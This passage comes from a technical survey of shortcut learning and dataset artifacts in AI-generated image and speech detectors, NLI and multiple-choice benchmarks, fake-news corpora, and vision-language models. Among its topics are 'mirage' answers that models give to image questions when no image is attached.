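Format doesn't account for every difference between detectors either. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports a method that seemed to improve when GenImage pictures were heavily compressed, because the photographs were already JPEGs and initially degraded less than the generated images. Correcting for format changed that trend, but the ranking of generators by how easy they were to detect stayed the same.

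A detector can also give a confident wrong answer when preprocessing fails. Singh and colleagues' system combines five scores from three detectors, and three of the scores depend on the same preprocessing step. When four scores were missing and the fifth indicated a real image, the system gave a probability of 0.9985 that the image was generated. The model that combines the scores was trained without any missing scores. Requiring scores from at least two different detector designs prevented the error.

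### Silence in speech recordings

ASVspoof 2019 is a widely used dataset of genuine and synthetic speech. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that its genuine recordings had much longer silences at the start and end than its synthetic ones. Speech synthesisers usually don't produce these silences, because developers trim them from the training recordings.

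The researchers gave a small network one number for each recording, the length of the opening silence in seconds, and no information about the voice. The network's equal error rate was 15.12%, compared with 50% for guessing. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine recordings at the same rate as it accepts synthetic ones.

Full detectors had lower error rates, but they seemed to use silence too. One detector's error rate rose from 7.35% on the original test recordings to 35.32% after Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence. A detector trained with silence might do badly on trimmed recordings just because they are unfamiliar, so the researchers also trimmed the training data. The error rate of RawNet2, an established detector, still rose from 3.61% to 15.50%.

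Starting from a large pretrained speech network does not remove the problem. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, left such a network, WavLM, unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its layers. These are the equal error rates for one layer:

| | Tested with silence | Tested without silence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with silence | 1.48% | 7.75% |
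| Trained without silence | 5.37% | 5.99% |

When the test recordings were trimmed, the classifier trained with silence lost more than 6 percentage points, while the one trained without it lost less than 1. This suggests that the first classifier relied on silence, since losing useful sound should have hurt both. At the other layers, the classifiers trained with silence lost up to 19.9 points.

### Separating synthesis from dataset preparation

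Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, divide the properties of a recording into three groups:

- traces of synthesis, such as errors in how a synthesiser builds the sound wave
- choices in preparing the dataset, such as trimming silence or setting the volume
- effects of the channel, such as telephone compression, which can affect genuine and synthetic speech alike

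A detector has a shortcut, in their definition, if a preparation choice predicts the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation also encodes that choice. Channel effects can raise the error rate without any shortcut. To tell the two apart, the researchers alter one property of the test recordings and measure the change in detection cost, a weighted total of missed fakes and false alarms, at a fixed threshold:

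relative change = (cost after − cost before) / cost before

Their edits include adding four seconds of digital silence or noise at either end, removing a band of frequencies, adding background noise and changing the volume. They apply each edit either to the synthetic recordings alone or to both the synthetic and genuine recordings. Added silence is the cleanest test because it leaves the speech intact. Removing frequencies below 2 kHz from both classes made every detector perform worse, but Rubio and colleagues think this destroyed real evidence of synthesis.

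Silence at the start of the synthetic recordings raised one detector's cost from 0.004 to about 0.26, a relative change of almost 64. For another detector, trained with random trimming of silence, the cost rose from 0.203 to about 0.30, a relative change of 0.49. GSM telephone compression caused similar relative changes in the two detectors, at 0.81 and 0.68. More training data didn't solve the problem when the new data had the same difference in silence.

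The relative figures exaggerate the contrast because the first detector's initial cost was small. Even after the added silence, its cost was slightly lower than the trimmed detector's. It was also lower on the unaltered recordings of ASVspoof 2021, a later test set (0.302 compared with 0.442). So the first detector had learned more than the length of silences, although silence strongly affected its answers. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of trimming because the trimmed detector's training also included added noise, echoes and simulated telephone compression.

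The detectors process only about four seconds of audio, so the padding may also have displaced some speech. That loss is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the detector trained with trimming improved slightly when both classes received the same padding.

### The equal-processing test

Researchers start the test by listing differences in how the genuine and synthetic files were prepared. They can then process both classes identically, as Grommelt and colleagues did, and see whether the detector still separates them. They can also give one class the other's processing, for example by compressing a generated PNG or trimming a genuine recording, and measure how much the score changes.

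Ricker and colleagues measure this change for each image as the detector's score after processing minus its score before, where 1 means "generated" and 0 means "real". If processing destroys evidence, scores for real images should rise towards 0.5 and scores for generated images should fall towards it. If the detector has learned to associate the processing with one class, both should move towards that class. For the overall measure, they add the average changes for real and generated images, take the absolute value of the total, and average the result over several quality levels, which gives a number from 0 to 2.

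To check the measure, the researchers trained three detectors with known compression differences. They then tested published detectors, including AIDE and B-Free.

| Detector | Average change, real images | Average change, generated images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied compression on both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Only generated images compressed | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |
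| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |

AIDE behaved much like the detector whose training data had only the real images compressed. AIDE's own training data combined ImageNet photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures, as one part of GenImage does, so the format difference is a plausible cause. Another possible cause, suggested by Ricker and colleagues, is that AIDE relies on fine detail that JPEG compression alters. The scores are consistent with both explanations. B-Free's developers had matched its real and generated training images.

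Accuracy can hide this behaviour. In one of the two datasets, AIDE's average accuracy rose with compression because it had been giving many real photographs high scores, and compression lowered those scores. Compression at quality 90 also lowered the average score for generated images from 0.80 to 0.14, so AIDE would have labelled most of them "real" with apparent confidence.

Images that go through the same final processing can still differ because of earlier compression. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a dataset with generated images in JPEG and real ones in WebP, another compressed format. Saving everything as JPEG would compress the generated images twice on the same 8 × 8 grid, and a detector could learn that pattern instead of signs of generation. File names don't reliably show an image's history. Ricker and colleagues excluded one set of generated "PNG" images because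 they had previously been JPEGs.

Detectors can perform well across file formats, at least the ones researchers try. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that its method, retrained entirely on PNGs, performed well on PNGs and on JPEGs at qualities 95 and 75.

### When a processing trace is evidence

A user who only wants to catch fakes may not care whether a detector responds to synthesis or to file format, as long as it works, and sometimes this is reasonable. Müller and colleagues accept what is audible during silences as evidence, because real recordings contain faint background and microphone noise that a synthesiser may not reproduce. They object to using the length of the silence, because anyone can change it by trimming the file.

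The same question arises with encrypted network traffic. Classifiers cannot read its contents, so they rely on addresses, timing and other visible information to identify applications or malware. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) examined 19 datasets and found that network addresses and port numbers often predicted the label. Replacing them with zeros lowered a neural network's accuracy on all six datasets tested. On the ransomware dataset, it fell from 39.05% to 28.71%. Masking other suspicious fields had mixed effects. Wang and colleagues still see a use for such fields in controlled industrial networks, where addresses rarely change.

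A processing trace is good evidence of a file's class if it goes with that class in actual use as well as in the training data, remains in the file until it reaches the detector, and is hard for an opponent to change. A company that receives every genuine recording directly from its own app could reasonably treat an unexpected format as a warning sign, though the format would show only that the file didn't come directly from the app. Traces in pictures from social networks rarely meet these conditions, because the platforms often compress and resize uploads, and anyone can save a generated picture as a JPEG.

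The length of silence also fails as a cue for synthetic speech when the dataset changes. Elabid and Arar trained a classifier on silence measurements alone. Its equal error rate was as low as 18.82% on ASVspoof 2019, but between 49% and 59%, depending on the settings, on In-the-Wild, a collection of public recordings of well-known people. The typical opening silence in that collection was 0.00 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.24 seconds for synthetic ones, the reverse of the pattern in the training data.

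## Text classified correctly with the decisive part removed

Image files and recordings carry traces of the equipment and software that produced them. Artifacts in text often come from the people who wrote or collected the examples, and they are easy to miss because they consist of ordinary words. Researchers look for them with a partial-input test, which removes the part of the input that should decide the answer and checks whether a model can still answer correctly.

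### Hypotheses without premises

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, which the model should take as true. The model labels the hypothesis "entailment" if the premise makes it true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if it could be either. For example, given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. Nobody should be able to label these hypotheses without the premise.

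The example comes from the instructions for SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on just the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypotheses, without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

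Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same thing with a neural network on ten datasets. The network beat the majority baseline on six. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 35.5% | 55.5% |
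| SPR | Software filled in templates | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

To find out which words gave the label away, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word occurred with each label:

share of a label for a word = occurrences of the word with that label / all occurrences of the word

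"Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses that Gururangan and colleagues examined, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, probably because the easiest way to contradict a caption about an activity is to say that the person is asleep. "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, which Gururangan and colleagues attribute to the many dogs in the photographs. Entailments tended to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", while neutral hypotheses often added a reason or purpose. The workers who wrote the hypotheses may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions, which included an example about a dog that contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

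Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five words or fewer were entailments.

In other datasets the network had different clues. One contained many ungrammatical hypotheses, most of them labeled "not entailed". In SPR, the network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which requires some knowledge of experts and campaigns but no premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, because the model uses a fact about the world rather than a habit of the people who wrote the data.

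The test is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only version of the language model ELECTRA as a baseline.

### Deleting words one at a time

A hypothesis-only classifier learns from incomplete inputs. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, instead took models trained on complete inputs and shortened what they received. Their method, input reduction, scores each word by its effect on the model's confidence in its original answer:

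importance of a word = confidence with the word − confidence without it

The method deletes the least important word, rescores the rest, and repeats this as long as the answer stays the same. The researchers estimated the scores from gradients to save time, and tried several deletion orders to find the shortest text that kept the answer.

One of their models answered questions by selecting words from a passage. In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Given the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

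In another example, the passage gives the practice grounds of two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The method first deleted "Broncos", which it ranked as the least important word. The question no longer showed which team it was about, but the model still selected the Broncos' ground, Stanford University. Its confidence scores for the start and end of the answer went from 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.92 and 0.88. Both scores stayed near 0.9 as the method deleted more words, down to "Where did practice Super?", and fell to 0.40 and 0.50 only after it deleted "Where".

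Confidence was slightly lower on average for the remnants, on both the reading questions and SNLI. One SNLI hypothesis, "Two man is dancing on the street", was cut to "dancing" and kept the label "contradiction", but confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. Still, the remnants were very short, averaging 2.3 words for the reading questions and 1.5 for SNLI. When people saw only the remnants, their score on the reading questions dropped from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100, and their accuracy on entailments dropped from 76.4% to 27.7%.

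Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. The models' training had not rewarded them for being unsure about a remnant. When they retrained the reading model to spread its probability evenly over the possible answers to remnants, the average remnant grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words and accuracy on normal questions hardly changed.

Input reduction searches for fragments that preserve the answer, so it finds the worst cases rather than typical ones. It also can't show how the model treats a complete question about the other team. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would test that directly.

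### Answer options without the question

Large language models can pass a partial-input test without being trained on partial inputs. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions and told them to use any strategy necessary. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 chose the right option for 55.7% of questions from ARC, a school science benchmark.

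The researchers also compared direct answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, and in 15 when it was removed. Without the question, giving GPT-5 Mini more room to reason raised its accuracy only slightly.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they chose answers in several ways. One model picked "1.5" because it looked like the "messiest" number. Others recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones ("Spiders eat insects, not grass") or tried to work out the missing question. When models guessed the question on ARC, the guess matched the real one 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong. On MMLU, a set of college-level questions, the figures were 77% and 13%.

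This is some evidence that the models reconstructed the question and then answered it, but there are other possible explanations. A model that has already picked the right option some other way is more likely to guess a question that fits it. The models may also have seen the questions in training, although no guess matched the original word for word. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks for this, including whether the reasoning mentioned cues they had planted in the options. The reasoning passed, but they treat it only as soft evidence.

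### Screening questions against one model

If a model can answer some questions from the options alone, an obvious remedy is to remove those questions. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine's judicial qualification commission publishes for candidates to the appeal courts.

Claude Haiku 4.5 received only the options for each question, eight times in random orders, and chose correctly 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, while random guessing would produce fewer than one in the whole set. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku answered correctly at least five times, along with nine that had too few readable answers, which left 8,128. Without the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on those, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

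Some of a model's score can come from favoring one position, since the correct answers were not spread evenly over A, B, C and D. To correct for this, Ovcharov multiplied the share of a model's answers in each position by the share of correct answers there, and added the four results. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions, so its position preference alone would give it a score of 28.7%.

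| Model | Score without the question | Expected from position habit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.493 | 0.253 | +0.240 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | 0.244 | +0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.257 | 0.242 | +0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 |

The screen found questions whose answers were easy to guess. On a sample of the rejected ones, 11 of 12 other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% without seeing the question. But the questions it kept were those whose wrong options fooled Haiku, and a model that knows the law better may not be fooled by the same options. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various".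 The two adjectives look alike in Ukrainian, but only the first appears in the Civil Code, so anyone who knows the code can reject the second without seeing the question.

GPT-5.6 also agreed with Haiku's choices less often than most of the other models did. This fits the explanation, but Ovcharov did not test the explanation directly.

Another possible explanation is that the stronger models remembered the exam, which has been public since July 2024. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each question in a sample and asked models to supply its exact wording, which nobody could derive from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the material. But they were no better at answering those questions from the options alone. The check did not include GPT-5.6, the model with the largest excess.

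Rewriting the options did not work either. When Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet 4.6's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score that far below chance means the options still carry information, because a model could score higher by avoiding its first choice. Gururangan and colleagues had warned of a similar problem with SNLI. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word then points to the other two labels.

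LEXam, drawn from Swiss university law exams, was the only set of questions that couldn't be answered from the options alone. Its options refer to a numbered list in the question, as in "i and iii", so they mean nothing on their own. GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% without the questions and 80.8% with them. Ovcharov's main result comes from one exam and one screening model, and a screen that used several models might be more reliable. The study also doesn't include a comparison with human lawyers, who might do well from the options alone too.

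### A fake-news corpus solved from its subject labels

In the ISOT corpus, a popular collection for training fake-news detectors, a label beside each article can replace the article itself as the basis for classification. The corpus combines 21,417 genuine articles from Reuters with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Detectors trained on it often reach 99% accuracy. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) investigated what they had learned.

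The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of articles marked fake that are fake, with recall, the share of fake articles that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier given only each article's subject label, and none of its text, had an F1 of 1.000. All genuine articles were labeled "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones had one of six other labels.

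Most detectors do not use this label, so Verma also looked for leaks in the text. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles were also in the training set, word for word. Removing the agency name and the duplicates lowered the F1 of a simple word-based classifier only from 0.994 to 0.981, and also deleting the 1,000 most informative words lowered it only to 0.926. The strongest signs of a genuine article included "said" and the names of weekdays, while those of a fake one included "video" and "featured image". These words reflect the house style of a news agency and of websites, which no list of forbidden words can fully remove.

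Verma then trained detectors on some subjects and tested them on others. The genuine articles were about politics in training and world news in testing, and the fake articles were split by subject in a similar way. Verma ran this test on both DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and the best word-based classifier. Average precision, the ranking measure used for the horse photographs, does not depend on the detector's threshold.

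| | Word-based, random split | Word-based, new subjects | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.259 |
| F1 at the original share of fakes | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.689 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |

The first row overstates the damage, because only 11.9% of the articles on new subjects were fake, compared with 46.1% in the random split. When fakes are rarer, the same rate of false alarms produces more false alarms for each fake caught, so precision falls. Verma therefore also drew test samples with the original share of fakes, which recovered most, but not all, of the word-based classifier's loss. Its false-alarm rate, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 0.6% to 5.5%.

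DistilBERT outperformed the other detector on familiar subjects but did worse on new ones, where it marked almost everything as fake. Its development results did not reveal this problem, as its F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles about the training subjects. Four more training runs from different random starting points gave similar results.

Testing on later articles would not have exposed the problem either, because the publishers' styles changed little over the period. The word-based classifier's average precision was still 0.996 on the most recent articles.

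Finally, Verma tested the detectors on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance, and all were less accurate than calling every statement true. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles about 415, so the change in length may explain some of this failure. The test on new subjects is also imperfect, since the subject labels partly reflect the publication and the date. But a detector that judged truth should do better than chance on fact-checked claims, and the subject-only result shows that the subject label alone is enough for a perfect score on ISOT.

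### What success on partial input proves

In 2018, many researchers took the hypothesis-only results as evidence against models that receive both sentences, too. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it didn't. The best of three models that received both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The team concluded that such models relied heavily on artifacts.

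Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that success on partial input shows only that the data contain another way to get the answer. A model trained without the premise has to use whatever clues remain, but a separate model trained on complete inputs may or may not rely on those clues, and may well use the premise.

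To find out, they chose SNLI pairs whose label a simpler model could predict, usually from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, in which she walked an ox through a green field. The new premise had her sitting on an ox in the Sahara, which changed the correct label to entailment. A model that ignored the premise would still give the old label and get every rewritten pair wrong.

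The language model RoBERTa, trained on complete SNLI pairs, gave the new label in about 73% of 300 cases. It was right in 90% of cases where a contradiction became an entailment, but in only 42% of cases where a neutral pair did. In a related task, a small group of answers stayed wrong and highly confident after the edit, which the researchers attribute to strong artifacts. So RoBERTa usually used the premise, but not reliably enough to rule out the shortcut in any particular answer.

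Rewriting premises by hand is slow. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen pair. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the right label is "neutral". They count how often a model changes its answer, using only pairs it had not already called neutral. Deleting the premise instead would give the model a kind of input it has never seen, so its answer could reflect either a habit of ignoring premises or confusion about the missing one.

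In tests of supervised models and language models on ten datasets, reliance on partial input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the swapped part as it received more worked examples, even though its accuracy improved. The random swap is an easier test than a careful rewrite, because a model could pass it by detecting that the two sentences share no words, without understanding either.

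These tests show whether a model uses the missing part when it has it, but not whether success without that part came from a surface cue or from sensible inference. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for multiple-choice questions. Three models try to answer from the options alone and guess the question, and the item counts as having a shortcut only if they get the answer right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one. For example, if the options include a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model uses a shortcut if it picks the can because it is the only drink, but not if it works out that the question is about recycling. When GPT-5 compared the guessed and real questions, it agreed with human judges 82% of the time, whereas calling every item sound would have agreed 64% of the time.

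The rule still depends on the model's account of what it guessed, so changing the suspected cue is a stronger test. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger did this with a question about what could best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only the options, which were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It correctly chose the engine, and its stated reason was that the engine was the only item not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but belongs in a kitchen, Gemini chose the glass bottle. If it had worked out the question from the options, it could have chosen the stove.

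## Questions about images answered with no image

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. The simplest partial-input test for such a model is to send the question without the picture. The model often answers anyway, as confidently as if it had received the picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) credits the name for this failure, "mirage", to Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, who described it in *MIRAGE* (March 2026). A mirage answer can be correct, because the question may reveal the answer, but it isn't based on a picture.

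### Two hundred questions without pictures

Asadi and colleagues used 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays and handwriting to birds and floor plans. They sent each question to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with no image and no mention that one was missing. GPT-5 then classified each response by whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

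On average, the models answered questions about images over 60% of the time when no image was provided. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each gave correct microscopic details for the tissue it named. Gemini 3 Pro gave a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd.

The researchers then added a common type of evaluation instruction, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence. The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. The instruction is meant to tie answers to the picture, but it also implies that a picture was provided.

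All the questions imply to some extent that there is an image. One asks what type of fracture is visible "in this chest X-ray", and the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to questions that could otherwise have been read as general knowledge. People do ask questions this way, but models might answer without an image less often if the wording were more neutral.

GPT-5 also judged its own answers. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model and compared its judgments with human labels. The smaller model agreed well with people on blank images but counted too many mirages when the image was the wrong one. Since the 200 questions came with no images, judging errors probably don't explain most of the result.

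### Invented diagnoses and failed uploads

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis. Every prompt said that one image was attached, but none was. Their requests covered five kinds of image, including a skin mole, a brain MRI and a chest X-ray, and they repeated each request 200 times. The invented diagnoses tended towards disease, including conditions that need urgent treatment.

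Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training data, since people tend to collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy. The request for a diagnosis may also have encouraged the model to find one. In the 200-question test, GPT-5 reported that a missing chest X-ray was completely normal, which could be just as dangerous for a patient with pneumonia.

The practical risk is that an upload fails and nobody notices. A connection can time out, or software that passes a case from one program to another can drop the file and still send the question. If the output were a missing-image warning, somebody could attach the image again. But if the model produces a report in the usual format, with findings and an impression, a doctor who sees only the report cannot tell that the image was missing.

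Asadi and colleagues found that consumer chat apps acknowledged missing images more often than the programming interfaces that developers use. This advantage disappeared when the input included a line stating that there was one attachment. Software could easily generate such a line from its own records even when the file is lost.

### The mirage score

The mirage rate covers questions with no reference answer. For benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score:

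mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

MMMU-Pro is a benchmark of college-level questions about diagrams, paintings, scans and other pictures. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without the images. Its accuracy with the images was 76.0%, so its mirage score, the ratio of the first accuracy to the second, was 0.63.

These answers indicate how well GPT-5.1 could answer using only the text. They are not evidence that it overlooked the missing images, because the prompts required the models to select exactly one option.

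The score also doesn't correct for random guessing. The questions had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A model that was 76.0% accurate with images and guessed at random without them would therefore score 0.33. Subtracting 25 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers its score to 22.9 / 51.0, or 0.45.

This correction affects a main claim of Asadi and colleagues, that accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy images added in every combination of model and benchmark. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images, which is 22.9 points above chance, and images added 28.1 points. The claim therefore holds for the raw score but not for the corrected one. For Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions, the published counts contradict the claim even without the correction. The model scored 37.9% without images, and images added 39.9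 points, though those counts may come from a different run.

Still, luck can't explain GPT-5.1's score of 47.9% on 1,730 four-option questions. Either the question text contains usable clues, or the model had seen some of the questions in training.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. On the private test questions, it outperformed the radiologists and every multimodal model in the comparison.

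The model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it probably hadn't seen the questions. But the model had 100,000 practice questions in the same style, and the radiologists presumably did not. Its success doesn't show that models given the X-ray rely on the same clues in the text, and the same limit applies to the hypothesis-only classifiers for sentence pairs.

### Telling the model to guess

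Asadi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 the same questions with a notice that the image had been removed and an instruction to take its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 2.

If the unprompted answers had been random guesses, the notice should have made no difference. The researchers conclude that a model proceeding as if the image were there uses patterns it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but the notice also asked the model to write down its reasons, so more than one thing changed. Memory might also contribute, since adding a benchmark's name to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. Whatever the cause, a test that tells a model to guess can underestimate how much the model gets from the text.

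### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, to make benchmarks depend on images again. Every model being compared first answers all the questions without images. The filter removes any question that at least one model got right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with images. The table shows the results for three models on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images.

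| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before filtering | 1,730 | 2,000 | 1,042 |
| GPT-5.1, no images | 47.9% | 43.9% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no images | 49.6% | 49.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no images | 44.6% | 37.9% | 32.1% |
| Removed by the filter | 75.3% | 74.3% | 77.0% |
| Three random guessers would remove | 58% | 49% | 49–58% |
| GPT-5.1 with images, before / after | 76.0% / 67.1% | 65.5% / 41.1% | 61.5% / 15.4% |
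| Gemini 2.5 Pro with images, before / after | 68.0% / 68.2% | 65.9% / 39.1% | 63.5% / 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with images, before / after | 81.0% / 72.8% | 77.8% / 52.3% | 68.8% / 23.2% |

The row for random guessers is arithmetic and not a result from the study. If n models guess independently among k options, the expected share of questions that at least one gets right is:

share removed = 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n

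Three guessers would remove 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option ones. MMMU-Pro had four options in this study, and MedXpertQA-MM has five. MicroVQA's prompts allow up to five, but the guessing rate Ahmed and colleagues calculate for it implies that some questions have fewer.

So a filter would discard half the benchmark or more even if the models guessed at random, and each added model would increase that share. With ten such models, it would discard 94% of four-option questions.

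A model that knows some answers has fewer left to guess, so most of the actual removals may not have been luck. If GPT-5.1 could work out 30.6% of the MMMU-Pro answers from the text and guessed the rest at random, it would be expected to get the 47.9% it scored, and about 300 of its 829 correct answers would be lucky. Asking each question several times with the options in a new order, as Ovcharov did with the Ukrainian judicial exam, would separate many of the lucky answers from those that can be worked out from the text.

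The filter itself also causes part of the fall in accuracy, because it keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. A model that ignored images and always repeated its text-only answer would score zero on these questions, even if its original score came entirely from lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing with five options, which suggests that the remaining questions have misleading text or are unusually hard.

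The ranking of the models changed on two benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that text clues had inflated some of the original scores. The changes are small. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about five questions out of 428, and on MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro by about ten out of 514. Asadi and colleagues caution that the filtered scores are only useful for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

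### Results on newer models

Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions from ten collections, once with the images and once without. The table gives averages across the models for six of the collections.

| Collection | Answered without image | Mentioned missing image | Correct without image | Correct with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 39% | 43% | 12% | 89% |
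| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 33% | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays) | 48% | 36% | 31% | 67% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 75% | 13% | 61% | 74% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | 80% | 3% | 41% | 43% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 86% | 0% | 57% | 60% |

The models were more likely to point out that the image was missing when it mattered most, as with scanned documents. They rarely or never did so on the medical exams and microscopy questions, where having the image barely improved their accuracy. Question format might explain much of this pattern, since the last three collections are multiple choice and a list of options encourages a model to pick one. Among questions of the same format, the link between answering without the image and not needing it was weak or absent, except for yes/no questions.

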